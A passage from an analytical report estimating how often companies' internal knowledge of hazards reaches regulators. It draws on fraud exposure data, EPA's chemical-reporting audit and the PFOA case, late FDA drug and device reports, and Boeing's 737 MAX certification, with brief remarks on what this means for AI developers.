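Employees rank first in the table, but they exposed only about one in eight of the 216 frauds. If a third of frauds become public, employees expose about 4 percent of all frauds. The real share is probably higher, because some journalists may have received secret tips from employees. The table also covers only frauds that became public, so it can't show who would have been best placed to expose the rest.

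Financial rewards appear to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under US law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. These rewards matter most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care did not have a larger share of frivolous lawsuits, which suggests that the rewards had not led to a large increase in bad claims.

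In 82 percent of the cases that named the employee who exposed the fraud, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed. Half of the auditors that exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with 15 percent of auditors at companies where an employee or another outsider exposed it.

In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of listed companies more protection against dismissal for reporting fraud. Employees' share of exposures then fell from 18 to 13 percent, and Dyck and colleagues conclude that the protection had no visible effect. But most of that fall reflects a rise in auditors' share from 6 to 24 percent over the same period, which left a smaller share for every other group. Excluding auditors, the employees' share fell from about 19 to 17 percent. Employees' share still didn't increase, but this is only weak evidence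 that the protection failed, especially as the data end two years after the law passed.

### How safety hazards differ

Auditors check a listed company's accounts every year, and analysts and short sellers earn money by studying them. Together these three groups exposed 39 percent of the frauds in the table. Most safety hazards get no such scrutiny. An outsider usually has no right to see a failed component test and seldom earns anything by finding one.

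Even close inspection misses some problems. Government inspectors at nuclear plants do not check all of a plant's tasks each year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. When an inspector finds a problem, the plant's own reviews, tests and audits have already missed it. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) used data from more than a thousand inspections, accounted for violations that inspectors did not detect, and estimated how much detection rates varied between inspectors.

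On the other hand, an accident can expose a hazard without any informant. If a part breaks in flight, investigators examine it whether or not an engineer ever complained. One-third may therefore be too low an estimate of how many hazards of this kind eventually become public, though people may have died by then. The estimate may be much too high for hazards that cause no visible accident, such as a chemical that slightly raises the cancer rate among thousands of people. This matters to anyone who wants to apply the figure to AI developers or use it to set penalties.

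## Chemical companies and the health studies they had not reported

Unreported problems can be counted more directly in the American chemical industry than in accounting fraud. In the 1990s more than a hundred chemical companies searched their own files under an amnesty and gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thousands of documents about health hazards. Comparing those documents with what the industry had already reported gives a rough estimate of how often safety hazards reach regulators.

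### What a company must report

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act took effect in January 1977. It covers any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If the company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must "immediately inform" EPA, unless it knows that the agency already has the information.

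Congress did not trust chemical companies to report health risks voluntarily. In *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson (1994) trace the reporting rule to evidence that asbestos companies had kept health data secret, and to a release of the insecticide kepone into Chesapeake Bay that nobody disclosed until it had badly damaged aquatic life. In *Toxic Substances*, the former EPA officials Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016) add the case of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

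The threshold for reporting is low. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) explains that the evidence need not be conclusive, and that preliminary results and even phone calls can count. A company must consider how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. For the most serious effects, such as cancer and birth defects, it must report even if it thinks exposure is unlikely. It may not weigh the product's benefits against the risk.

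EPA interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days until 2003, when it extended the limit to 30 calendar days. EPA's *Reporting Requirements* allows 90 days to report contamination that is not an emergency, but requires a phone call at once if it is. The time starts when any employee who can appreciate the significance of the information obtains it. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by waiting for a committee to review a toxicologist's result.

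Section 8(e) does not require companies to look for hazards. A company that never tests a chemical may have nothing to report, so the number of notices depends partly on how much testing companies do.

### Telling the employee what happened

Individual employees can be personally liable under section 8(e). EPA treats them as having done their duty once they pass the full information to a designated supervisor or official, as long as the company has a reporting procedure that it publicises internally and actually follows. The procedure must:

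- specify what employees have to report, and how
- warn them of the civil and criminal penalties for failing to report
- tell an employee who submitted a finding, in good time, whether the company sent it to EPA
- if the company did not send it, inform the employee of the protected right to report directly to EPA.

Managers who run the procedure stay personally liable for getting the information to the agency.

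Employee surveys have found that one cause of silence is the belief that someone else has already reported the problem. A chemist who hears nothing after an internal report may assume that the company told the regulator. Under the duty to reply, the chemist learns that the company did not, and learns where to take the finding.

The rule is weaker than it seems. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* states that the duty to report is binding but the agency's guidance is not. A company without a reporting procedure mainly leaves its staff exposed to personal liability. There is little evidence on whether the rule works, because EPA's published totals do not separate employees' direct reports from company disclosures.

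### The audit of 1991 to 1996

By 1990, EPA's enforcement cases suggested that some companies were explaining away alarming results. They would weigh a study that found tumours against other evidence, decide that the overall risk was small, and not report it. Companies complained in turn that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its penalties were high enough to discourage anyone from checking old files. EPA denied changing anything but offered a one-time amnesty, the Compliance Audit Program. The terms appear in EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991):

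- A company paid $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other late study.
- No company paid more than $1 million in total.
- EPA gave up any further penalty for the late reporting of those studies.
- Every study submitted counted as a violation, and as a prior violation if the company broke the rule again.

EPA also warned that it would pursue companies that stayed out of the program. It first gave participants until October 1991, but soon allowed extensions for those with large archives (EPA 1991). The search for toxicity studies ended in October 1992, and the whole program ended in May 1996. EPA announced settlements with the participants in October 1996.

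According to EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*, 123 companies took part in the program, which brought in about 10,500 submissions. In the fourteen years before June 1991, the entire industry had sent EPA just over 1,250 initial notices.

If companies should have reported everything they submitted under the program, the surfacing rate before the audit was

1,250 / (1,250 + 10,500) = 10.6 percent.

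The 1,250 notices came from all chemical companies, while the 10,500 submissions came from only 123. Companies outside the program presumably had unreported studies too, and participants may have missed or withheld some of theirs, so the true rate could be below 11 percent.

### Did companies send too much?

Industry reasonably objected to counting the 10,500 submissions as violations, because the program encouraged companies to submit studies they had never needed to report. Under the penalty policy that EPA used a few years later, an ordinary late report could cost a thirtieth of $25,000 for each day of delay, or about $300,000 a year. A company with a study one year overdue could therefore expect to save money by submitting it and paying $6,000 if it saw more than a 2 percent chance of being penalised. A company reached the $1 million cap after submitting 167 animal studies and paid nothing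 for any further studies. Companies made about 85 submissions on average, but several paid the full $1 million.

The rules were also unclear. Hathaway and her co-authors, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, write that the program arose because EPA and industry had understood section 8(e) differently. In December 1991, with the search already under way, a group of participants sent EPA a list of questions about which health effects they had to report. EPA answered in April 1992. It also withdrew its guidance on environmental contamination and postponed that part of the audit.

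Some of the studies may not have been late. The reporting duty covers information from before 1977 if someone at the company reviewed it after the law took effect. An old report that nobody had opened since 1970 could therefore become reportable because of the audit. The hazard it described would still count as one that someone at the company had once known about.

The surfacing rate depends heavily on how many of the submissions companies really had to make:

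| Share of audit submissions that were reportable | Reports missing before the audit | Implied surfacing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,500 | 11% |
| 50% | 5,250 | 19% |
| 32% | 3,400 | 27% |
| 10% | 1,050 | 54% |

The 32 percent comes from a later batch of studies by the chemical company DuPont. According to AI Analytics' *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*, a copy of an EPA case record, DuPont sent the agency 176 rat inhalation studies, starting in July 2006. It labelled 57 as section 8(e) reports and the other 119 as "for your information". EPA found that the 57 met its criteria for reporting. These studies cover one company and one type of test, so they are weak evidence about the 10,500 submissions, but they show that a large share of a company's backlog can fall below the reporting threshold.

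The number of notices in later years gives another rough check. Before the audit, companies sent about 87 notices a year. From mid-1991 to November 2013, they sent about 335 a year, not counting the audit submissions. If reportable findings were as frequent before 1991, companies reported about 26 percent of them. This is close to the 27 percent in the table, but the match may be a coincidence, because companies may have done more testing in the later period and may have kept sending in doubtful results.

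A rate between 10 and 30 percent fits the evidence better than one above 50 percent. The higher rate is hard to believe because it would mean that about nine in ten audit submissions were unnecessary, although most companies probably paid for each one and accepted a violation on their record.

An amnesty that covers only the regulator's penalties gives companies little reason to reveal their most damaging studies. A company lost at most $6,000 by handing over a minor animal study, but evidence of harm to its workers or neighbours could bring lawsuits costing many millions. DuPont joined the program and settled in October 1996, but EPA did not receive the company's most important human data on one of its chemicals until 2001.

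### PFOA at DuPont and 3M

From 1951, DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) for its Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. The chemical stays in human blood for years. In 1981, DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and found the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. By 1987, it also understood that tap water near the plant contained more PFOA than the 1 part per billion allowed by its own community guideline.

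EPA learned of both findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for residents suing DuPont over their drinking water. He had obtained the documents through the lawsuit. The dates below come from a settlement memorandum published by EPA (2013).

| Finding | DuPont had it | EPA received it | Source | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA crosses the human placenta | June 1981 | March 2001 | Residents' lawyer | Nearly 20 years |
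| Tap water exceeds DuPont's guideline | 1987 | March 2001 | Residents' lawyer | About 14 years |
| Three rat studies of related chemicals | July and August 1997 | December 2004 | DuPont, during settlement talks | 7 years |
| High PFOA levels in the blood of 12 residents | By early August 2004 | September 2004 | Residents' lawyer | About 6 weeks |

In May 1997, EPA asked DuPont, under the plant's waste permit, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later but left out the 1981 placenta data.

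DuPont argued that the 1981 data merely confirmed what it had already reported from animals and did not establish a substantial risk. EPA considered the data highly significant, because until then it had evidence of the transfer only in animals. Even if DuPont was right, the data would have helped a regulator judge the risk to people.

EPA calculated that the maximum penalty for withholding the placenta data was $183.8 million, based on 7,204 days of delay. In 2005 it settled all eight of its claims against DuPont for a $10.25 million penalty, plus $6.25 million that the company would spend on environmental and educational projects. The penalty was the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained, but it was less than 6 percent of the maximum for the placenta claim alone.

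EPA accepted so much less because it might have lost in court. A judge who found that the missing data had not directly disrupted the agency's work could have cut the maximum penalty for the placenta claim to $6.1 million. A five-year time limit could have cut it to $16.6 million or blocked the claim.

The earlier amnesty also weakened the case over tap water. DuPont claimed that EPA had waived the duty to report contamination while the two sides worked out the audit's rules. The judge said she was "having great difficulty making sense" of how the audit documents fitted together. EPA then limited its claim to the years 1992 to 1996, which reduced the penalty it could seek for the water data to about $1 million. An amnesty with vague terms can protect a company from penalties for information it never handed over.

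The case against DuPont seems to have made other companies report more. EPA saw a significant increase in section 8(e) notices after it filed its first complaint in July 2004. Reporting may also have increased before the audit. EPA's numbering of notices implies that it received 778 in the twelve years to the end of 1988 and 306 in the first nine months of 1989. A single company submitting its backlog could account for much of that increase, but such a large change is unlikely to reflect a sudden rise in newly discovered hazards.

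3M made PFOA and sold it to DuPont. It also made a related chemical, PFOS, used in stain repellents. According to Auer and his co-authors, EPA learned about PFOS in the late 1990s from company disclosures, substantial-risk notices reporting that the chemical was present in people and wildlife worldwide. 3M then agreed to stop making it. In 2006 the company paid about $1.5 million to settle claims that it had been late in reporting other chemical data, which it had found in an audit of its own files.

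Both companies had evidence of harm well before these dates. *The Devil They Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examined internal DuPont and 3M documents made available through litigation. It concluded that the industry knew by 1970 that chemicals in this family were highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed, about forty years before the public health community did. Section 8(e) did not exist in 1970, so the companies broke no reporting rule by staying silent then. The documents are also a biased sample, because lawyers sought them to prove a case.

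Litigation exposed the PFOA data only because people living near one plant had a reason to sue and their lawyer gave EPA what he found. Where no group has a reason to sue, a hazard could stay hidden for longer than twenty years.

### Reports that stopped at the regulator

Information that reaches EPA does not always reach the public, because a company can claim that parts of a notice are confidential, including the name of the chemical. For example, the public version of the settlement gives the type of test and the dates for the three rat studies that DuPont handed over in 2004, but does not name the chemicals. A worker who handled one of those chemicals could not learn of the finding from that document.

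GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a 2005 report by Congress's auditors, found that chemical companies claimed much of their data as confidential, which limited what EPA could share. Five years later, EPA's inspector general concluded that the agency's procedures favoured protecting companies' information over giving the public access to health and safety studies. The inspector general also concluded that EPA had no assurance that companies were submitting all the notices they should. Denison quotes both conclusions in *EPA IG report*.

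EPA can also fail to publish the notices it receives. It had been posting new ones online since 2001, but the news site The Intercept reported in November 2021 that the agency had received at least 1,240 since January 2019 and had made only one public. EPA resumed publication the following year. For almost three years, companies could comply fully with the law while the public learned almost nothing from their notices.

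The regulator may also read too much into the absence of notices. Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, describes how EPA measured the success of its new-chemical reviews. Each year it took about 30 substantial-risk notices on chemicals it had previously reviewed and checked whether a present-day review would have caught the problem. For 2005 and 2006, EPA concluded that it would have in every case, and told Congress that 100 percent of new chemicals posed no unreasonable risk. EPA was counting every chemical without a notice as safe, although companies had no general duty to test their products.

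Section 8(e) is still in force, and EPA (2026) asked the White House budget office in April to renew its approval for collecting the notices. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* for the renewal counts 25,222 initial notices from 1977 to mid-December 2025, and the agency expects about 552 a year from roughly 35 companies. Three decades after the audit, 3M told EPA that parts of the guidance were confusing or outdated. The agency agreed that it was out of date and planned to publish a new draft for comment in 2026. EPA (2025) had already replaced its penalty guidance with an interim policy. Nearly all notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests.

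## Drug and device makers' late reports to the US regulator

EPA's amnesty showed that chemical companies had held back thousands of studies, but not how long they had held most of them. Drug and device makers report more often, and they have to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learned of a problem. FDA records when each report arrives, so researchers can measure delay across a whole industry.

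### What makers must report, and when

A device maker has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The 30 days start when the maker becomes aware of the information "from any source", according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the online text of the federal rule. FDA considers the maker to know anything in its possession and anything it could learn by testing the device or contacting the person who complained. A separate eCFR provision shortens the limit to five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

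Drug makers have 15 calendar days to report an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, life-threatening reactions, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it. Drug makers must report these events whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused them.

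A single report is weak evidence of a hazard, because a patient who has a stroke while taking a drug might have had it anyway. FDA looks for patterns across many reports, so it wants to receive all of them, and early. It gets few device reports from anyone but the makers, who send more than 95 percent of those in its public device database, MAUDE (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

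### How late the reports are

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined the 4,432,548 first reports that 3,028 device makers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1,613,079 drug makers' reports from January 2004 to June 2014. The device figures below come from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, and the drug figures from Healio's *Reporting of serious AEs to FDA often delayed by drug companies* (2015).

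| Time until FDA received the report | All device reports | Device reports with usable dates | Drug reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the deadline (30 days for devices, 15 for drugs) | 71.0% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Later, but within 180 days | 4.5% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| No usable date | 15.5% | – | – |

Makers filed between 14 and 29 percent of device reports late. The lower figure includes only the 600,497 reports that were definitely late, while the higher one also includes 685,094 without a usable date. Leaving out the date breaks a rule in the eCFR, but some of those reports may have arrived on time, so BMJ Group's claim that makers missed the deadline for over 1.2 million reports is too strong.

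Two-thirds of the late device reports took more than 180 days, compared with a quarter of the late drug reports. Slow paperwork may explain why a maker misses a deadline by a week, but it is a poor explanation for a delay of six months. Some makers may have spent the time checking what happened, but the device rule already lets them file an incomplete report, explain what is missing and send the rest later.

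The makers supply the starting dates themselves, and Everhart and colleagues could not check them, so a company could look more punctual than it was by giving a later date. The same weakness could affect any deadline that starts when a company learns of a problem, including deadlines for reporting AI incidents.

### A few makers and sudden batches

Schneider attributes 25.2 percent of the late device reports to Becton Dickinson, 19.5 percent to Medtronic and 10.1 percent to Dentsply, a total of 54.8 percent. Thirteen devices accounted for 50.4 percent of them, according to Medical Device Network. Lateness on this scale is therefore not normal for the industry, and the average is a poor guide to a typical maker.

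Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 late reports, or 7 percent of the total. Its maker had been steadily sending reports on time, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Everhart told AHCJ, an association of health journalists, that such batches suggest makers may be holding back information, though perhaps not in a nefarious way.

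A Becton Dickinson spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 after an FDA inspection in March 2020. The spokesperson said its late reports came from that review, not from customer complaints it had delayed reporting. The company filed about 151,000 of the late reports. If they all came from those records, roughly one record in thirteen described something the company had never recognised as reportable.

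Without the inspection, Becton Dickinson might never have sent those reports, and the late share for all devices would then have been up to a quarter lower. The industry's figures therefore look worse when a firm searches its files and reports what it failed to send on time than when it never searches.

### Whether deaths come in later

Drug makers were slower to report deaths than other events. According to the Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*, 88.3 percent of death reports arrived on time, compared with 90.7 percent of reports of other events. Death reports were therefore about a quarter more likely to be late (11.7 against 9.3 percent). The difference remained after Ma and colleagues accounted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other drugs the patient was taking, who had told the maker, and whether the report was electronic or on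 paper. They thought makers might take extra time to verify deaths, but noted that the rules don't allow this.

The device figures show the opposite pattern. Of all device reports about deaths, 7.4 percent were definitely late, compared with 12.8 percent of those about injuries and 14.0 percent of those about malfunctions. The comparison is rough, because the undated reports may not be spread evenly across the three groups. Makers also often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, as MedTech Dive notes, and those misfiled reports could be the late ones.

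Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent of those about low-risk devices. A few products could account for much of that gap, since a small number of devices produced half of all the late reports. Together, the two studies show that companies don't reliably report serious cases first, but they don't establish that companies hold back the most serious ones longest.

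Makers have faced few consequences for reporting late. Rita Redberg, the editor of the journal that published the drug study and later a co-author of the device study, wrote in 2015 that FDA had taken no disciplinary action over missed deadlines. But the regulations allow FDA to withdraw a drug's approval when the maker fails to report, as Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Drug Industry's Unacceptable Delays in Reporting Adverse Events To the FDA* (2015) points out.

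### Reports that never arrive

Both studies start from reports that the FDA received, so neither can measure what share of the events known to makers reached the agency. Suppose makers learn of 150 reportable events, report 90 on time and 10 late, and never report the other 50. In the FDA's database, 90 percent of reports would be on time, but makers would have reported only 60 percent of the events on time.

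Ma and colleagues thought their own figure was probably too low because FDA warning letters had accused some makers of classifying serious events as less serious than they were. A stroke that a company files as a minor complaint is not subject to the 15-day deadline, so it would not count as late.

An inspection can show how events drop out. FDA inspected Novo Nordisk's American company in January and February 2025, and described what it found in FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), a warning letter. The company sells semaglutide, the active ingredient of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Events had failed to reach the agency in several ways:

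- Staff and contractors rejected a case if the person reporting it thought the drug was not responsible. One patient was left disabled by a stroke while taking a related drug, liraglutide, and the company discarded the case because the patient did not blame the drug.
- They rejected other cases for lacking a patient identifier, although inspectors found identifiers in the original records. One of these was a death.
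- A report of suicidal thoughts waited for a medical review from December 2024 until inspectors pointed it out in February. The company filed it 58 days after receiving it.
- A doctor told a company representative that a patient taking semaglutide had committed suicide. FDA still had not received that case when it sent the letter in March 2026.

A repeat of the drug study with newer data would count the case of suicidal thoughts as late and leave out the suicide.

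Staff at Novo Nordisk found the first of these problems themselves. The company opened an internal investigation in April 2024, after discovering that it had not sent FDA all the reports it should have, and traced the fault to its written procedure. It closed the investigation that December without confirming that the missing reports had been sent, and left the faulty definition in the current version of the procedure. It told FDA that it had submitted all the cases by 6 February 2025, the day before the inspection ended. FDA replied that it could not verify this.

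The rejections look more like the result of bad rules than a plan to hide deaths. Novo Nordisk noted in its analysis that the exclusion was consistent with regulations abroad, but not with American ones. The FDA stressed that the letter does not mean the drugs caused the deaths, according to HealthDay. But an uncorrected bad rule can keep evidence from a regulator as effectively as a deliberate decision, even if no employee feels they are concealing anything.

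Inspections revealed that reports were missing from both Becton Dickinson and Novo Nordisk, so the number of inspectors matters. In February 2025 the US government laid off about 180 people at FDA's device centre, though it later reinstated some. Everhart told AHCJ that the cuts would very likely most affect monitoring of devices already on sale.

### Philips's breathing machines

In 2021 the Dutch company Philips recalled ventilators and machines for sleep apnea, a disorder in which people repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep. The recall covered more than 15 million devices worldwide. The foam used to quiet them could crumble and release particles and fumes into the air patients breathed.

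ProPublica and a partner newspaper found that Philips had withheld more than 3,700 complaints about the problem from the FDA over eleven years. The company handed them over after the recall. It had held more than 2,500 of them for over two years.

The table lists some of the information the company had before it notified FDA in April 2021. It draws on ProPublica's account and on FDA (2021), a list of inspectors' observations that was not a final finding.

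| Date | What Philips had | Time before it told FDA |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | A returned machine with foam particles inside | 10 years 10 months |
| November 2015 | An e-mail about a sister company that was servicing ventilators because of degrading foam | 5 years 5 months |
| April 2016 | A laboratory report showing that foam from returned ventilators had broken down | 5 years |
| April 2018 | An engineer's e-mail to the foam supplier about a "potential safety concern" | 3 years |
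| January 2019 | A test in which a sleep apnea machine gave off too much formaldehyde | 2 years 3 months |
| December 2020 | An assessment that the degraded foam posed a significant biological risk | 4 months |

The length of the disclosure delay depends on which row counts as knowledge of the hazard. Counting from the laboratory report of April 2016 gives five years. This is fairer than counting eleven years from 2010, because one dirty machine was hardly proof of a defect, whereas by April 2016 someone had examined the foam and found what was wrong with it. Philips says it became aware of the problem's potential significance only in early 2021, which would make the delay a few months at most.

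Philips said it had at first decided that the complaints did not need reporting and later submitted them "out of an abundance of caution". The FDA told ProPublica that the company had held many complaints it should have sent. As at Novo Nordisk, whether the regulator received the reports depended on how the company itself classified them.

The number of complaints is in dispute. FDA inspectors searched Philips Respironics' records for words such as "particles", "foam" and "black" and found over 222,000 complaints, according to RAPS's *FDA inspection turns up more problems for Philips Respironics*. Citeline's *'A Very Broad Search'* (2021) reports that Philips called the search very broad. The company's own analysis had found about 110 complaints of degraded foam from 2014 to 2017, according to MedTech Dive. ProPublica's count of 3,700 reports is the most useful, because Philips itself labelled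 most of them "foam degradation" when it finally filed them, though with hindsight.

More than a dozen engineers and safety supervisors attended urgent meetings about the foam in 2018, and the supplier had seen photographs of it falling apart. FDA says it first heard of the danger in April 2021 and responded at once, but ProPublica later investigated and argued that the agency had failed to alert the public in the years before. By FDA's account, at least a dozen people knew about the problem for three years before the agency did. If each had independently had the 12 percent chance of reporting outside the company that employee surveys suggest, at least one would probably have done so.

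ProPublica reported that the company's medical director, Hisham Elzayat, refused to sign a revised evaluation, submitted to the FDA in 2021, that lowered the threat from "crucial" to "marginal".

After the public learned of the problem, FDA received 105,000 reports between April 2021 and September 2023, including 385 of deaths, according to MassDevice. The total is about 28 times the number of withheld complaints. Publicity prompts people to report illnesses that have other causes, and Philips says the reports are not evidence that its devices did harm. Still, some users had noticed black particles for years without knowing that they meant anything.

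The case also shows a limit of counting reports, because a serious hazard can produce relatively few of them. If Philips filed all 3,700 complaints by the end of 2022, they made up about 0.6 percent of the late reports in the device study. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *With every breath* found that Philips and its sister companies had been late with at least 60,000 complaints since 2010, so the foam complaints were a small part of even their own backlog.

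A federal court ordered Philips's American subsidiary to improve its safety practices. CEPR, an advocacy think tank, wrote about the case after a congressional audit of device recalls in December 2025. At that time, neither the company nor any employee had faced a fine or prison.

### Vioxx and the results of trials

Reports on individual patients can't reveal every hazard. Heart attacks are common, so a doubled risk among a drug's users may go unnoticed until someone compares them with people who don't take it. The maker usually has that comparison first, because it runs the trials.

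Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. By March 2000 a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, called VIGOR, had found more heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx than in those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck told FDA and the public soon afterwards, but argued that naproxen protected the heart. The article on the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. It left out three more, which Merck had reported to FDA the month before. The researchers later said that these occurred after the cut-off date for the analysis. FDA did not add the heart findings to the drug's label until April 2002.

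Merck was less open about two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal studied company documents released in lawsuits for a 2008 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*. In April 2001 an internal analysis had found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. Merck did not promptly give that analysis to FDA. In July 2001 it sent one that largely left out deaths after patients had stopped taking the drug. This analysis showed 29 deaths against 17, which made the hazard look much smaller.

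Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The regulator knew the VIGOR result within weeks, and the delay came in turning it into a warning, whereas the delay over the Alzheimer's trials began inside the company. A company could file every report on an individual patient within 15 days and still withhold the table needed to understand them.

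### Reports that FDA kept from the public

FDA received some device reports on time but did not pass them on. Under a scheme called alternative summary reporting, the agency for about two decades let certain makers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of individual reports. This saved work for the makers and the agency, but FDA did not put the summaries in MAUDE, the database where doctors and researchers look for problems.

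Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of the scheme in March 2019. With FDA's permission, makers had used it to report at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 outside MAUDE, the public database. In 2016, MAUDE showed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden files. FDA ended the scheme in 2019 and released records of more than five million incidents going back to 1999.

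## Boeing and the 737 MAX

An aircraft maker has to satisfy the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design is safe before airlines can fly it. That review depends heavily on what the maker's engineers tell the agency during development. Boeing's 737 MAX passed it in March 2017. One of the planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

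The crashes led Congress to demand Boeing's internal records, which show when its staff first knew of several problems. The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That objection applies more to the report's judgments of motive than to its dates, most of which come from Boeing's e-mails and test records.

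Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down anything new in the aircraft. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders.

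### Employees who act for the regulator

Under delegated certification, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer check and approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing pays these authorised representatives, but in this role they are supposed to serve the FAA. In principle, this gives the FAA people inside the firm who see problems early.

The committee documented four instances in the MAX program in which authorised representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2016, for example, one representative warned colleagues about how faulty sensor data could affect MCAS and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing's test pilots discounted the warning, and the representative did not tell the FAA. Not every instance broke FAA rules.

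Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, while it was certifying the MAX, and more than 520 people responded. Thirty-nine percent had experienced what they saw as "undue pressure", and 80 percent of those had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents cited heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion from serving both Boeing and the FAA.

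The survey became public only because a whistleblower gave it to the committee. At a hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97 percent of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. Employees who understand the process may still be afraid to use it. John Hamilton, a chief engineer, said that Boeing trained its managers on undue pressure and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response and agreed with it.

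A later Senate report based on whistleblowers' accounts also described undue pressure on engineers and production staff, according to AirInsight's *Whistleblower report critical of FAA oversight on Boeing*.

### The slow simulator test

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a flight simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will react within four seconds. An engineer described the test in an e-mail on 1 November 2012, and Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew about it.

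Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of giving those documents to the FAA, and that no rule required it to do so. The public learned of the test at the October 2019 hearing, seven years after the e-mail.

Some Boeing managers were also unaware of the problems with MCAS. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved a more powerful version of the system in March 2016. He told the committee that he had not known then about the simulator test, the reliance on a single sensor or the possibility of repeated activation. A regulator that had questioned only Teal would not have learned about these problems.

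Teal said he had always known that this kind of failure would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. The FAA's administrator also said that the agency had known MCAS could fail in this way and that pilots trained for it. Neither addressed whether pilots would intervene in time, which the test had put in doubt. One slow response is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it was a good reason to test more pilots.

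### How Boeing described MCAS to the FAA

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, but in May 2013 a group of employees met to discuss how to describe it. According to the minutes, they feared that emphasising it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only within the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. An authorised representative agreed.

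In September 2020 a Boeing lawyer replied that employees had repeatedly identified MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it "new". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators and that it was technically part of Speed Trim, but criticizes that description for drawing attention away from what the software could do. A joint review by several aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups within the FAA in fragments. The reviewers believed the agency would probably have demanded a closer analysis if its technical staff had fully understood MCAS.

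The most important omission came on 30 March 2016. Within hours of Teal and another manager approving the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the software from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the more powerful version until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

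Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS, but the officials deciding what pilots needed to know had outdated information about it. This problem would not show up in a simple count of disclosed and undisclosed hazards.

### The alert that did not work

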